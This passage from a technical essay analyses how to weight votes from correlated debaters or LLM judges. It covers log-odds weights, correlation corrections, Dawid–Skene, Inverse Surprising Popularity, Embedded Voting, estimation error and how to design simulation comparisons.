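Here 0.973 is the probability that at least one of C, D and E is right, and 0.343 is the probability that all three are. The two rules give different answers only when A and B agree and the other three all oppose them. A and B are right in such a split on 1.73% of all questions, and the other three are right on 1.37%, so weighting raises accuracy by just 0.36 percentage points.

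Now suppose that A and B always vote alike. The log-odds rule always follows them, so its accuracy falls to 0.800. Equal weights let C, D and E overrule the pair when they are unanimous, which gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.343 = 0.847. The log-odds rule squares the pair's odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, although the second vote adds no information. A unanimous C, D and E should overrule the pair, because their odds are 12.7 to 1 and the pair's are still only 4 to 1.

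Partial correlation does similar damage. The table assumes that C, D and E still err independently of everyone else.

| Correlation between A and B | Right weight for A and B when they agree | Accuracy, log-odds weights | Accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| 0.1 | 2.46 | 0.882 | 0.883 |
| 0.3 | 2.06 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.800 | 0.847 |

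The second column is ln[(0.64 + 0.16ρ)/(0.04 + 0.16ρ)], the log odds that A and B are both right rather than both wrong. It falls below the other side's 2.54 at a correlation of only 0.07, and above that value equal weights are the best possible rule for this panel. These numbers don't depend on the generator, because the accuracies and ρ fix the whole joint distribution when only two debaters are correlated.

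### Three ways to correct the weights

The simplest correction is to treat copies as one voter. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing a panel into blocs whose members are correlated only with one another, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc by the log-odds of its accuracy. If A and B are exact copies, the pair gets a total weight of 1.39, and the rule scores 0.847, the best possible.

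This correction goes too far when the members of a bloc are only partly redundant, because the bloc's single vote doesn't show whether they agreed. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5 and the experimenter picks one of them at random when they disagree, the panel scores 0.847, while the best rule scores 0.867. Even so, voting by blocs can beat a direct majority. Pivato cites Owen (1986) for the general argument that an indirect vote, like an electoral college, can be more reliable when voters within a subgroup are correlated. Suppose five debaters have accuracy 0.7 and three of them are copies. The copies decide a direct majority vote, so it scores 0.7. Giving the copies one vote between them and each of the other debaters one vote raises the score to 0.784.

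A more gradual correction multiplies the list of log-odds weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix:

corrected weights = R⁻¹ × (log-odds weights),

where R contains the correlations between the debaters' right/wrong records and has ones on its diagonal. For a group of k equally accurate debaters who share a correlation ρ and are uncorrelated with everyone else, this divides each weight by 1+(k−1)ρ. The group's total weight is then one debater's log-odds multiplied by the group's effective number of voters. For A and B at ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a total of 1.85, close to the correct 1.79. It tells the experimenter to let a unanimous C, D and E overrule the pair once ρ exceeds 0.09, where the exact threshold is 0.07. Exact copies leave R without an inverse, so the experimenter has to merge them first.

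A related formula, linear discriminant analysis, is exact for normally distributed scores whose covariances are the same under both answers. It multiplies the inverse covariance matrix by the debaters' average scores in favor of the right answer. It is less accurate here, where the votes are right or wrong and the average score is p − ½. Under this formula, A and B can still overrule the others until the correlation between them reaches 0.31.

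The exact method uses the whole joint distribution. If A and B vote yes and the others vote no, then either A and B are the ones who are right, or C, D and E are. The best rule compares the probabilities of these two patterns and picks the answer that goes with the larger one. Five debaters have 32 patterns, which form 16 pairs of this kind, and the best possible accuracy is

Σ max[P(pattern), P(pattern with right and wrong exchanged)],

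summed over the 16 pairs. This assumes equally likely answers and errors that don't depend on which answer is right. For the standard panel under the pairs-only Bahadur formula, the sum is 0.779, ten percentage points above the majority's 0.678. The whole improvement comes from siding with the two after every three-to-two split.

### An accurate debater with a negative weight

Suppose that A has accuracy 0.8 and B has accuracy 0.7, and that B usually repeats A's vote but adds mistakes of its own:

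| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| A wrong | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.71, just under the maximum of 0.76 possible for these accuracies. When B agrees with A, A is right on 69 of every 88 questions, or 78%. When B disagrees, A is right on 11 of every 12, or 92%. Once we know how A voted, B's support for an answer therefore makes that answer less likely to be right, even though B is right 70% of the time.

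The log-odds in favor of A's answer are ln(0.69/0.19) = 1.29 when B agrees and ln(0.11/0.01) = 2.40 when B disagrees. The weights must therefore satisfy w_A + w_B = 1.29 and w_A − w_B = 2.40, so w_A = 1.84 and w_B = −0.55. The inverse correlation matrix also gives B a negative weight, −0.27.

With only these two debaters, the negative weight never changes the answer. It does once we add C and D, who err independently and have accuracy 0.7. If C and D both oppose A, their answer should win when B agrees with A, but A's answer should win when B agrees with C and D.

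| Rule for A, B, C and D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected log-odds weights | 0.795 |
| A alone | 0.800 |
| Leave B out, log-odds weights for A, C and D | 0.826 |
| Best possible rule, with a negative weight for B | 0.831 |

Ignoring the correlation makes the panel worse than its best member. Leaving B out recovers most of the loss, and giving B a negative weight adds only half a percentage point. I would be cautious about using the negative weight if the probabilities were estimated from data, since B is right and A wrong on only about ten questions in a thousand.

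If B copies A's vote but reverses it on a random sixth of questions, B's accuracy is still 0.7 and its correlation with A is 0.58. The correct weight for B is then zero, because B's vote contains no information about the answer that A's doesn't. At higher correlations, the correct weight is negative.

### Why symmetric panels need no reweighting

Now suppose that the joint distribution doesn't change if the debaters swap names, as in most of the generators for the standard panel. Every three-to-two split then carries the same evidence, no matter which three debaters agree, so the best rule can depend only on the number of votes. Shapley and Grofman show that if k of n voters support an answer, it is right with probability

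P(k right) / [P(k right) + P(n−k right)].

No weighted vote beats the majority as long as this is at least one half for every possible majority. For the standard panel it gives:

| Split | Independent | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.986 | 0.880 |
| 4–1 | 0.927 | 0.723 |
| 3–2 | 0.700 | 0.574 |

Correlation should make the experimenter much less confident in the majority's answer, but that answer is still the better choice in every row. Dividing all five weights by the same number does not change any decision.

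Shapley and Grofman also give an example in which the condition fails. One of three voters, chosen at random, is certain to be wrong, and each of the other two is right with probability 0.9, so all three have accuracy 0.6. If all three agree, they are all wrong, so the best rule follows a two-to-one majority but rejects a unanimous one. It is right 82% of the time, compared with 81% for majority rule. Shapley and Grofman connect such rules with negative correlation, and the correlation between any two voters here is −0.375. The condition also fails in the pairs-only Bahadur panel at ρ = +0.3.

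Equal accuracies and equal pairwise correlations guarantee this kind of symmetry only for two or three debaters. In a larger panel, some groups of three may be wrong together more often than others, and unequal weights could then help.

### When the best rule is quadratic

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe correlated votes with an Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. Let Jⱼ be 1 if debater j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. When the right answer is y, a pattern of votes J has probability proportional to

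exp(Σ hⱼ(y)Jⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ(y)JⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The field hⱼ(y) controls how readily debater j votes yes, and the coupling Wⱼₖ(y) controls how strongly j and k tend to vote yes together. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of yes are

constant + Σ[hⱼ(yes) − hⱼ(no)]Jⱼ + Σ[Wⱼₖ(yes) − Wⱼₖ(no)]JⱼJₖ.

The products of votes make this rule quadratic, so it can respond to whether two debaters agree, which no linear weighted vote can do. If the couplings are the same for both answers, the products cancel and leave an ordinary weighted vote whose weights are the differences between the fields. These weights generally differ from log-odds weights because a debater's accuracy also depends on the debaters it is coupled to.

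In a three-judge example with equal couplings, assuming independence gives the second judge a weight of +3.1, but the correct weight is −2.1. For one pattern of votes, assuming independence gives a 97% probability of yes, when the correct probability is 4%. The example is described as two similar judges and a different one, which understates how unusual it is. The two similar judges are right only 18% and 14% of the time, and that pattern of votes occurs on about one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the rule that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best rule.

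Most simulations in this field draw each debater's errors without regard to which answer is right, so the pairwise terms cancel. With the two answers coded as +1 and −1, each vote equals the right answer multiplied by +1 if the vote is right or −1 if it is wrong. The right answer appears twice in the product of two votes and drops out, so the product has the same distribution whichever answer is right. The right answer doesn't drop out of a product of three votes, so any departure from weighted voting in these simulations must come from dependence among three or more debaters.

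The highest-entropy version of the standard panel illustrates this, because it is an Ising model with no terms beyond pairs. Its log-odds in favor of the majority are 0.368 after a three-to-two split, 1.105 after four to one and 1.842 after five to none. These are exactly proportional to the majority's lead of one, three or five votes, so each vote has a weight of about 0.37, compared with 0.85 for independent debaters. The inverse correlation matrix gives a weight of 0.39.

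A quadratic rule matters when, for example, five debaters vote as a block if the right answer is yes and independently if it is no. Suppose each is right 70% of the time in both cases. A majority vote is then right 70% of the time when the answer is yes and 83.7% of the time when it is no, for an average of 76.8%. A better rule answers yes if the debaters are unanimous, even if they all voted no, and answers no otherwise. It is always right when the answer is yes and right 83% of the time when it is no, for an average of 91.5%.

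Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a version of this for large panels. In their model, every judge can be better than a coin flip while a rule that assumes independence keeps a fixed error rate, however many judges vote. The best rule's error rate falls to zero as the panel grows, because judges agree far more strongly when one answer is correct than when the other is. An experimenter could use this difference only by knowing how strongly judges agree in each case.

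### What one more debater adds

Correlation usually makes an extra vote less useful, but the previous two examples show that it can also provide information. Turkmen and colleagues separate these effects using mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the right answer, X a debater's vote and E its right/wrong record. If errors don't depend on the right answer, the information that debater j adds to a panel S is

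I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S).

The first term measures accuracy, the second measures how well the panel's votes predict the new vote, and the third measures how well the panel's errors predict the new debater's errors. The derivation starts from the new vote's uncertainty given the panel's votes and subtracts that vote's uncertainty given both the panel's votes and the right answer. Once the right answer is known, votes and errors contain the same information, so Turkmen and colleagues can replace one with the other. If errors depend on the right answer, the formula needs a fourth term.

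For a second debater joining a first, both with accuracy 0.7, the terms are:

| ρ | Accuracy | Redundancy | Error dependence | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0.192 | 0.281 |
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.126 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0 |

Raising the correlation doesn't necessarily help, even though error dependence has a plus sign in front of it. Going from ρ = 0 to 0.3 adds 0.062 bits through the third term but subtracts 0.108 through the second. At ρ = −0.43, by contrast, the two debaters are never wrong together, so whenever they agree, their answer is certain to be right.

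When accuracies differ, raising a positive correlation can also increase the information a second debater adds. If the first debater has accuracy 0.8 and the second 0.7, the second adds 0.077 bits when they are independent, nothing at ρ = 0.58, 0.010 bits at ρ = 0.71, and 0.034 bits at the maximum of ρ = 0.76. At the maximum, the weaker debater is never right when the stronger one is wrong, so the stronger one is right whenever they disagree. The same effect produced B's negative weight.

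A debater can add information without immediately raising the panel's accuracy. A second independent debater with accuracy 0.7 adds 0.100 bits of information but leaves the panel's accuracy at 0.7, because the two votes either agree or tie. The information becomes useful when a third debater can break the tie.

### When the most accurate debaters make the wrong panel

If errors are independent and the experimenter uses the best voting rule, the k most accurate debaters always form the best panel of size k. Turkmen and colleagues prove this by showing that a stronger debater's votes can be converted into those of a weaker one. For example, reversing a random sixth of the votes of a debater with accuracy 0.8 produces votes with accuracy 0.7. A panel with the stronger debater can therefore do at least as well as the same panel with the weaker one.

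The argument fails for correlated errors, because the imitation doesn't reproduce the weaker debater's correlations with the rest of the panel. In the earlier group of five, the three most accurate debaters are A, B and C, with an average accuracy of 0.767. If A and B have correlation ρ, the majority of this panel scores 0.864 − 0.064ρ. Replacing B with D lowers the average accuracy to 0.733 but makes the three debaters independent, and their majority scores 0.826. The panel with D scores higher when ρ exceeds 0.59, and by 2.6 percentage points if A and B are exact copies.

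Choosing models for diversity alone can be just as bad. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found an error rate of 16.3% for five models chosen by the information each one added and 17.0% for the five most accurate. A method that rewarded accuracy and penalized redundancy, but left out the error-dependence term, picked weak models early, and its error rate leveled off at around 17.3%.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, checked every possible panel of five or seven judges from their pools on four datasets. In all eight cases, some panel beat the panel of the most accurate judges on both majority accuracy and a measure of diversity. There are 201,376 ways to choose five judges from 32, so some panels would probably beat the top five by luck on a test of 1,000 items. The accuracy gains from swapping at most two judges were small, 0.1 to 1.1 percentage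 points.

Li and colleagues show that the diversity measure, which is based on squared correlations, can rise while the panel's average answer gets worse. For example, two pairs of identical judges with no correlation between the pairs have a diversity of 2 and an average correlation of 0.33. Four judges with pairwise correlations of 0.5 have a higher diversity, 2.29, but averaging their votes removes less error because their average correlation is higher.

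The best choice also depends on the size of the panel. Any number of copies of a model with accuracy 0.8 have a majority accuracy of 0.8. Three independent debaters with accuracy 0.7 reach only 0.784, but five reach 0.837. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives a similar result for groups that combine forecasts: a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and a large group mostly of the type whose members have the least covariance with one another. For large groups, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that diversity and accuracy trade off linearly.

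## Weighted voting when the weights must be estimated

So far the experimenter has known every accuracy and correlation. Anyone who runs a real panel has to estimate them, either from questions with known answers or from the votes alone. A realistic simulation therefore doesn't let the voting rules use the true values.

### Learning accuracies from labeled questions

Suppose the debaters first answer N questions whose answers the experimenter knows, and one debater gets c of them right. The obvious estimate of its accuracy is c/N, but a debater who got three out of three right would then have an infinite log-odds weight. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, which in effect adds one right and one wrong answer to each record. The weight becomes

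ln((c+1)/(N−c+1)).

A score of 3 out of 3 now gives a weight of 1.39. A score of 7 out of 10 gives 0.69 and 70 out of 100 gives 0.83, compared with the correct weight of 0.85 for an accuracy of 0.7.

The estimated weights are still noisy. Each has a standard error of about 1/√(Np(1−p)), which is 0.22 for a debater with accuracy p = 0.7 and N = 100 labeled questions. When the panel splits, this noise can give the wrong side more total weight.

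Take the earlier panel in which A and B have accuracy 0.8, C, D and E have accuracy 0.7, and all five err independently. Equal weights score 0.887 and perfect weights 0.891. Treating the estimated weights as normally distributed gives the average accuracy of learned weights:

| Labeled questions | 50 | 130 | 200 | 500 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with learned weights | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.891 |

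Weighted voting starts to outperform majority voting when the weights are estimated from about 130 labeled questions. With fewer, most of the loss comes from questions on which A and B disagree and the other three debaters split two to one. The majority's answer is the better choice on these questions, but weights learned from 50 labeled questions give the minority more total weight in about one in eight of them.

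Estimated weights need a much smaller sample to beat a majority vote when the debaters differ more in accuracy. For accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, weights learned from 20 questions score about 91%, compared with 87.7% for a majority vote. In the standard panel, all five accuracies are equal, so weighting can't improve on a majority vote, however large the sample.

*AGORA* derives a break-even size for judges who give ratings instead of votes. Learned weights lose about κ/N in accuracy, where κ depends on the judges, and a plain average loses a fixed amount Δ. Learned weights are therefore better once N exceeds κ/Δ.

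### Dawid–Skene step by step

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that estimates error rates without any known answers. For yes/no questions it works like this:

1. Guess the answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses as an answer key. Estimate how often the answer is yes (π), how often each debater votes yes when the answer is yes (α), and how often it votes no when the answer is no (β).
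3. Use these rates to compute the probability that each answer is yes, assuming that the debaters err independently.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses. A question that is 80% likely to be a yes counts as 0.8 of a yes question and 0.2 of a no question. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

Balasubramanian and colleagues write step 3 as a weighted vote in which a debater's weight is

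w = ln(αβ / [(1−α)(1−β)]),

plus a constant that depends on π and the error rates. The weight is zero if α + β = 1, since the debater then votes yes equally often whatever the answer is.

In the panel with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, the first pass gives estimated accuracies of 0.81 for A and B and 0.74 for the other three. These estimates are too high because each debater's own vote helps decide the majority. With enough questions, later passes remove this bias.

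However many questions there are, the model fits the votes equally well if we reverse every estimated answer and replace every accuracy p with 1−p. Starting the estimation from the majority answers normally leads to the version in which most debaters are more accurate than a coin flip.

The method also needs more data when there are more possible answers. On a K-point rating scale, it must estimate a K×K table of probabilities for each judge, and *AGORA* points out that a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each entry.

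### Why a bloc that agrees looks accurate

Suppose all five debaters have accuracy 0.7, but A, B and C form a bloc. On half the questions they share a single vote, so each pair has a correlation of 0.5. D and E err independently of everyone else.

A majority vote is right on 76.8% of questions. The best possible rule follows D and E whenever they agree, even against a unanimous bloc, and otherwise follows the bloc's majority. It is right on 80.2%.

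Dawid–Skene shifts weight toward the bloc when it should shift it away. Members of the bloc agree with the panel's majority on 87% of questions, and D and E on only 66%, so the first pass rates the bloc's members as more accurate. With unlimited questions, the algorithm's accuracy estimates settle at about 0.88 for members of the bloc and 0.61 for D and E. With the resulting weights, D and E can never change the answer, so the panel's accuracy drops to 74.2%, the same as a majority vote of the bloc alone.

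More unlabeled questions would not fix this. Two debaters can agree often because both are accurate or because they make the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. With five debaters, we have to estimate five accuracies and ten correlations from only ten pairwise agreement rates. Dawid–Skene gets a unique answer by assuming that all the correlations are zero, so it attributes the bloc's agreement to high accuracy.

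Fifty labeled questions would be enough to show that the algorithm overestimates the accuracy of each member of the bloc by 18 percentage points, since a debater's accuracy measured on 50 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points.

### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

Ai and colleagues propose two rules. The first, Optimal Weight, uses the log-odds weights for K options from the previous section, so the experimenter must know each model's accuracy. If the models' errors are independent, no other rule is more accurate.

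Inverse Surprising Popularity does not require knowing the models' accuracies. It uses how often each model gives each answer when another model gives a particular answer, and the experimenter can calculate these frequencies from unlabeled votes. It adapts the "surprisingly popular" rule that Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed for human crowds in 2017.

The original rule predicts how many votes each answer should get, given how everyone voted, and picks the answer whose actual count exceeds its predicted count by the most. The inverse version bases the predictions on the answers that the models did not give. If model j voted yes, it uses the rate at which the others vote yes when j votes no.

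With two options, Inverse Surprising Popularity simplifies to a weighted vote in which each model's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. The original rule uses the average rate of disagreement instead, so it gives the most weight to the models that agree least with the rest.

This simpler form also shows how little the inverse rule can differ from majority voting. With five independent debaters who are all better than a coin flip, any three have more total weight than the other two, so the rule always gives the majority's answer. An odd panel of independent debaters needs at least nine members before the rule can overrule a majority. Ai and colleagues give a nine-member example, with four perfect agents and five who guess, in which the majority is wrong on one question in 32 and their rule is never wrong.

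They also describe two ways to use Optimal Weight without labels:

- OW-L looks for the accuracies that best explain the observed agreement rates. With independent errors and accuracies xᵢ and xⱼ, two models should agree with probability xᵢxⱼ + (1−xᵢ)(1−xⱼ)/(K−1).
- OW-I takes the answers from Inverse Surprising Popularity as an answer key and scores each model against it. This is close to a single pass of Dawid–Skene with a different first guess.

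Both assume that agreement comes from accuracy, so the bloc misleads them too. With unlimited questions, the results for that panel are:

| Rule | Weight of A, B and C | Weight of D and E | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0.768 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.768 |
| OW-I | 1.93 | 0.68 | 0.742 |
| OW-L | 1.99 | 0.46 | 0.742 |
| Dawid–Skene | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.742 |
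| Best possible rule | – | – | 0.802 |

Inverse Surprising Popularity also favors the bloc, but its weights are too similar to change any decision.

### What the guarantees cover

An answer's "advantage" is the number of votes for it minus the number predicted for it. Ai and colleagues prove that, if errors are independent and models do at least as well as random guessing, the right answer's advantage is on average largest under Inverse Surprising Popularity, smaller under majority voting, and smallest under the original surprisingly popular rule.

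A larger average advantage doesn't imply higher accuracy. For five independent debaters with accuracy 0.7, the right answer's average advantage is 1.16 under the new rule and 1.00 under majority voting, yet the two rules give the same answer to every question because the new rule gives every vote a weight of 0.58 instead of 0.5. The theorem would be more useful if it bounded the probability of a right answer.

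Ai and colleagues extend the results to questions of varying difficulty. A model with ability β answers a question of easiness α correctly with probability e^(αβ)/(K−1+e^(αβ)), and the models err independently on any given question. The best weights are the abilities β, whatever the mix of difficulties. This extension covers correlation that comes from hard questions, but not the correlation within the bloc, whose members share mistakes even on questions of equal difficulty.

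### Tests with independent and related models

Ai and colleagues simulated four independent agents with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 10,000 questions with two to ten options. They broke ties in majority voting at random.

| Rule | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | 79.94% | 90.52% | 94.40% |
| Majority | 85.13% | 92.64% | 95.54% |
| Best single agent | 90.34% | 89.94% | 90.05% |
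| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 90.48% | 94.45% | 96.49% |
| Optimal Weight, true accuracies | 91.37% | 94.94% | 96.81% |

With two options, the gain of more than five points over the majority comes entirely from ties, because the new rule and the majority give the same answer on every three-to-one split. Four agents with these accuracies split two to two on 21% of questions. A random choice gets half of those right, while the agreement weights usually favor the stronger pair. A fifth agent would remove the ties and, with two options, the whole advantage.

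Ai and colleagues also tested panels of related language models. Each panel had a strong and a weak model from each of two families, chosen from GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi. They tested all six pairs of families on three datasets: UltraFeedback, where the models judge which of two responses is better; MMLU, a four-option knowledge test; and records from the Indian nonprofit ARMMAN, where the models predict whether a mother will listen to the next health call.

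OW-L, OW-I and Inverse Surprising Popularity beat majority voting in all 18 panels, by 1.0 to 7.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen and Llama models on the ARMMAN data, where OW-I raised accuracy from 76.27% to 83.97%.

Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods are robust to correlation. I think it mostly shows that weighting helps when models differ in accuracy. Every panel mixed strong and weak models and had an even number of votes, with no more than half coming from either family. In one ARMMAN panel, OW-L scored 85.32%, the same as the reported score of the best single model, so it may have followed that model. A harder test would put three related models against two unrelated ones of equal accuracy.

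That comparison did not include Dawid–Skene. In panels with one model from each of the four families, OW-L usually beat Dawid–Skene, but the margin was small when all four models were strong. OW-L scored 73.66% to Dawid–Skene's 73.08% on UltraFeedback, and 90.37% to 90.10% on MMLU.

### Simulations with the Ising model

Balasubramanian and colleagues, whose Ising model lets the correlations between judges depend on the right answer, first simulated independent judges. Each simulation had six judges and 200 items, and they averaged the results over 20 trials. They compared a plain majority vote with a weighted vote, using a form of Dawid–Skene to learn the weights from the unlabeled votes.

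| Judges | Majority | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Setup 1: all strong | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Setup 2: mixed, some unreliable | 0.597 | 0.726 |
| Setup 3: mixed, mostly weak | 0.520 | 0.611 |
| Setup 4: mixed, mostly good | 0.917 | 0.930 |

The second setup shows where the gain comes from. The first judge votes yes on 26% of items whose answer is yes and on 66% of items whose answer is no, so its correct weight is −1.71. The sixth judge votes yes 70% of the time whatever the answer is, so its correct weight is zero. A majority vote counts both as if they were good judges. The simulations include no run with the true weights, so it's unclear how much estimating them reduced accuracy.

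The next simulations used dependent judges and 1,000 items, with yes the right answer on 70% of them. The first used the model from the previous section in which judges agree far more strongly when one answer, here yes, is right. With one choice of parameters and many judges, about 84% of the judges vote no when the right answer is no. When the right answer is yes, about 98% vote the same way, usually for yes but for no on about one item in 20.

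The correct answer is no when 84% of the judges vote no, but yes when 98% do. A rule that assumes independence gets the second case wrong, and as the panel grows, its error rate approaches 3.7% with these parameters and 8.3% with the others tested. A large panel can avoid these errors by answering yes whenever a large enough majority votes either way.

In the other dependent simulation, a hidden factor shifts all the judges toward yes or no on each item, whatever the right answer is. The rule that allows for this factor is again more accurate, but by a much smaller margin. For a very large panel with the stronger of the two factors tested, the model implies an error rate of about 7.7% for this rule, compared with 8.2% for the rule that assumes independence.

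Balasubramanian and colleagues introduce these simulations as a comparison of methods trained on unlabeled votes, but the rules they describe for both dependent setups use the true parameters. The results therefore show how much a dependence-aware rule could gain, without showing how much of that gain would remain if the parameters had to be estimated.

### Embedded Voting

*Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu, 2023) makes the opposite assumption to Dawid–Skene. In its simulations, all agents are equally accurate and differ only in their correlations, so unusually strong agreement must indicate redundancy.

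Instead of voting, each agent scores 20 candidates by reporting each one's true value plus some noise. The rule then picks one candidate. Picking the best counts as 100% and picking the worst as 0%, so a random choice averages 50%.

Embedded Voting starts from an ideal case in which the agents form known groups and members of a group always give the same scores. For each candidate, the rule adds up the scores within each group and multiplies the group totals. Doubling the size of a group doubles every candidate's result, so the winner stays the same.

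In practice, the groups are unknown and may overlap, so the rule represents each agent by a vector of its scores, rescaled to a common mean and spread. Agents with similar scores have vectors that point in similar directions. In place of the groups, the rule uses a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into independent directions and measures the strength of each. For each candidate, the rule multiplies the squared strengths of the main directions and ignores the rest.

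In the main test, 20 agents share most of their noise and four others are independent. Delemazure and colleagues averaged the results over 10,000 choices:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Knows the true noise model | 95% |
| Embedded Voting, with or without 1,000 earlier candidates | 95% |
| Inverted covariance matrix, 1,000 earlier candidates | 95% |
| Approval: count the agents who rate a candidate above their own average | 92% |
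| Average of all scores | 88% |
| One agent alone | 85% |
| Inverted covariance matrix, current 20 candidates only | 80% |

Embedded Voting needs no labels, and with only 20 candidates it matches the rule that is given the parameters, within a margin of error of about one point. With two candidates it reaches 75%, compared with 86% for that rule, because two scores per agent give very little information about which agents resemble each other. It also falls short of that rule when both the shared and the private noise are large.

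The method depends heavily on the assumption that all agents are equally accurate. It would discount agents that agree with each other because they are accurate. The test also relies on detailed scores. A yes/no vote carries far less information about similarity, so 20 questions would probably be too few for a panel of voting debaters.

### When correlations are too noisy to use

The method in the last row of the table does worse than a single agent, although it is the best one available when the covariances are known. It weights the agents by the inverse of their covariance matrix, much like the correction in the previous section.

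A panel of n debaters has n(n−1)/2 pairwise correlations to estimate, or 276 for the 24 agents here. With few observations, some combinations of agents appear by chance to have almost no noise. Inverting the matrix of estimates gives those combinations very large weights, some of them negative. Delemazure and colleagues found the worst results when the number of candidates was close to the number of agents. Embedded Voting avoids this problem by dropping the weakest directions, which are the ones inversion magnifies.

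For normally distributed errors, we can calculate the cost. Suppose the experimenter knows the true values of N items and uses them to estimate the covariances. If perfect weights would leave a noise variance of V, the learned weights leave an average of

V × (N−1)/(N−n).

In the test with 24 agents, V is 0.20. A plain average has a noise variance of 0.70 and a single agent 1.01.

| Items with known values | 25 | 34 | 100 | 1,000 |
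|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance with learned weights | 4.84 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Learned weights beat the plain average when there are at least 34 items. With 25 items, they are almost five times as noisy as one agent. If the experimenter sees only the scores, differences between the candidates' true values make the estimates noisier, and the break-even point rises to 81 items.

Estimating the weights without knowing the candidates' true values doesn't bias them. A candidate's true value adds the same amount to every entry of the covariance matrix, which leaves the best weights unchanged. Delemazure and colleagues also argue that the weights come out too equal, because all agents react to the same candidate and their scores therefore look more correlated than their errors are. But in their own tests with 1,000 earlier candidates, the method matched the informed rule at every noise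 level they tried.

Estimating the weights does much less harm in small panels. If the five debaters of the standard panel gave scores, learning a full set of weights would raise the noise variance by 20% with 25 labeled items and by 4% with 100. The added noise would bring no benefit, since equal weights are already the best choice for this panel.

The richer models for yes/no votes need still more data because they have more parameters. For six judges, a model with independent errors has 12 parameters besides the base rate π. Balasubramanian and colleagues' model has 27 if the dependence between judges is the same for both answers and 42 if it differs. Balasubramanian and colleagues also criticize Ai and colleagues' main guarantees for assuming accurate agreement rates, which may take many questions to estimate.

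An experimenter can reduce the noise by estimating fewer numbers. In the earlier panel with two model families, one correlation within families and one between them can replace ten separate estimates. This assumes that correlations are similar for all pairs within families, and for all pairs between them.

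## How to run and score a comparison of rules

To compare rules fairly, the experimenter applies them all to the same simulated votes, over a range of accuracies, correlations and panel sizes. The experimenter also scores the best single debater, the plain majority and the best possible rule as baselines.

```
FIX IN ADVANCE   accuracies, correlations, panel sizes, generators,
                 rules, scores, N questions, R repetitions
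set the random seed once

for each generator and each setting it can produce:
    repeat R times:
        train = votes on questions for tuning
        test  = votes on N new questions, right answers drawn at random
        for each rule:
            tune it on train
            answer every test question from the votes alone
            credit = 1 if right, 0 if wrong,
                     1/t if the right answer is in a t-way tie
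        do the same for the best single debater, the plain majority
            and the best possible rule
    for each rule:
        report mean(credit of rule - credit of majority)
        and the standard error of that mean

report every setting, and only then any average
```

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend testing all combinations of the factors where possible, because changing one factor at a time hides interactions. This applies to voting rules because the value of weighting depends on accuracy differences and correlation together. They also suggest checking the code by including a method whose result is known. For example, a majority vote of five independent debaters, each correct with probability 0.7, should score 0.837.

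One pitfall is confusing the information available to the simulator with the information available to the estimator. Only the best possible rule should use the true joint distribution.

### What to compare the scores with

The choice of baseline can decide whether voting seems to work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, which was below the best model's 0.905 but above the average of about 0.746 and higher than 11 of the 15 models. They conclude that majority voting does not help, but someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained a lot from it.

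In a simulation, the experimenter should pick the best single debater by its true accuracy, because the highest score on the test questions is partly due to luck. In the standard panel, all five debaters have accuracy 0.7, but on 1,000 questions the top scorer gets about 0.714 on average. Using that score as the baseline would understate the majority's advantage by almost a third under the beta-binomial generator.

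Comparing a rule with the best possible rule shows how much room for improvement is left. In the earlier panel, where A and B have accuracy 0.8 and the other three have 0.7, equal weights are the best possible rule once the correlation between A and B exceeds 0.07, so a new rule can at most tie with the majority there.

### How many questions to draw

When all five of these debaters are independent, log-odds weights beat equal weights by 0.36 percentage points. The two rules disagree on only 3.1% of questions. If both rules answer the same N questions, only the disagreements contribute to the difference. With a disagreement rate d and an accuracy difference δ, its standard error is

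√[(d − δ²)/N] = √[(0.0310 − 0.0036²)/10,000] = 0.0018,

or 0.18 percentage points for 10,000 questions. If each rule had its own 10,000 questions, the standard error would be

√[(0.891×0.109 + 0.887×0.113)/10,000] = 0.0044,

or 0.44 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

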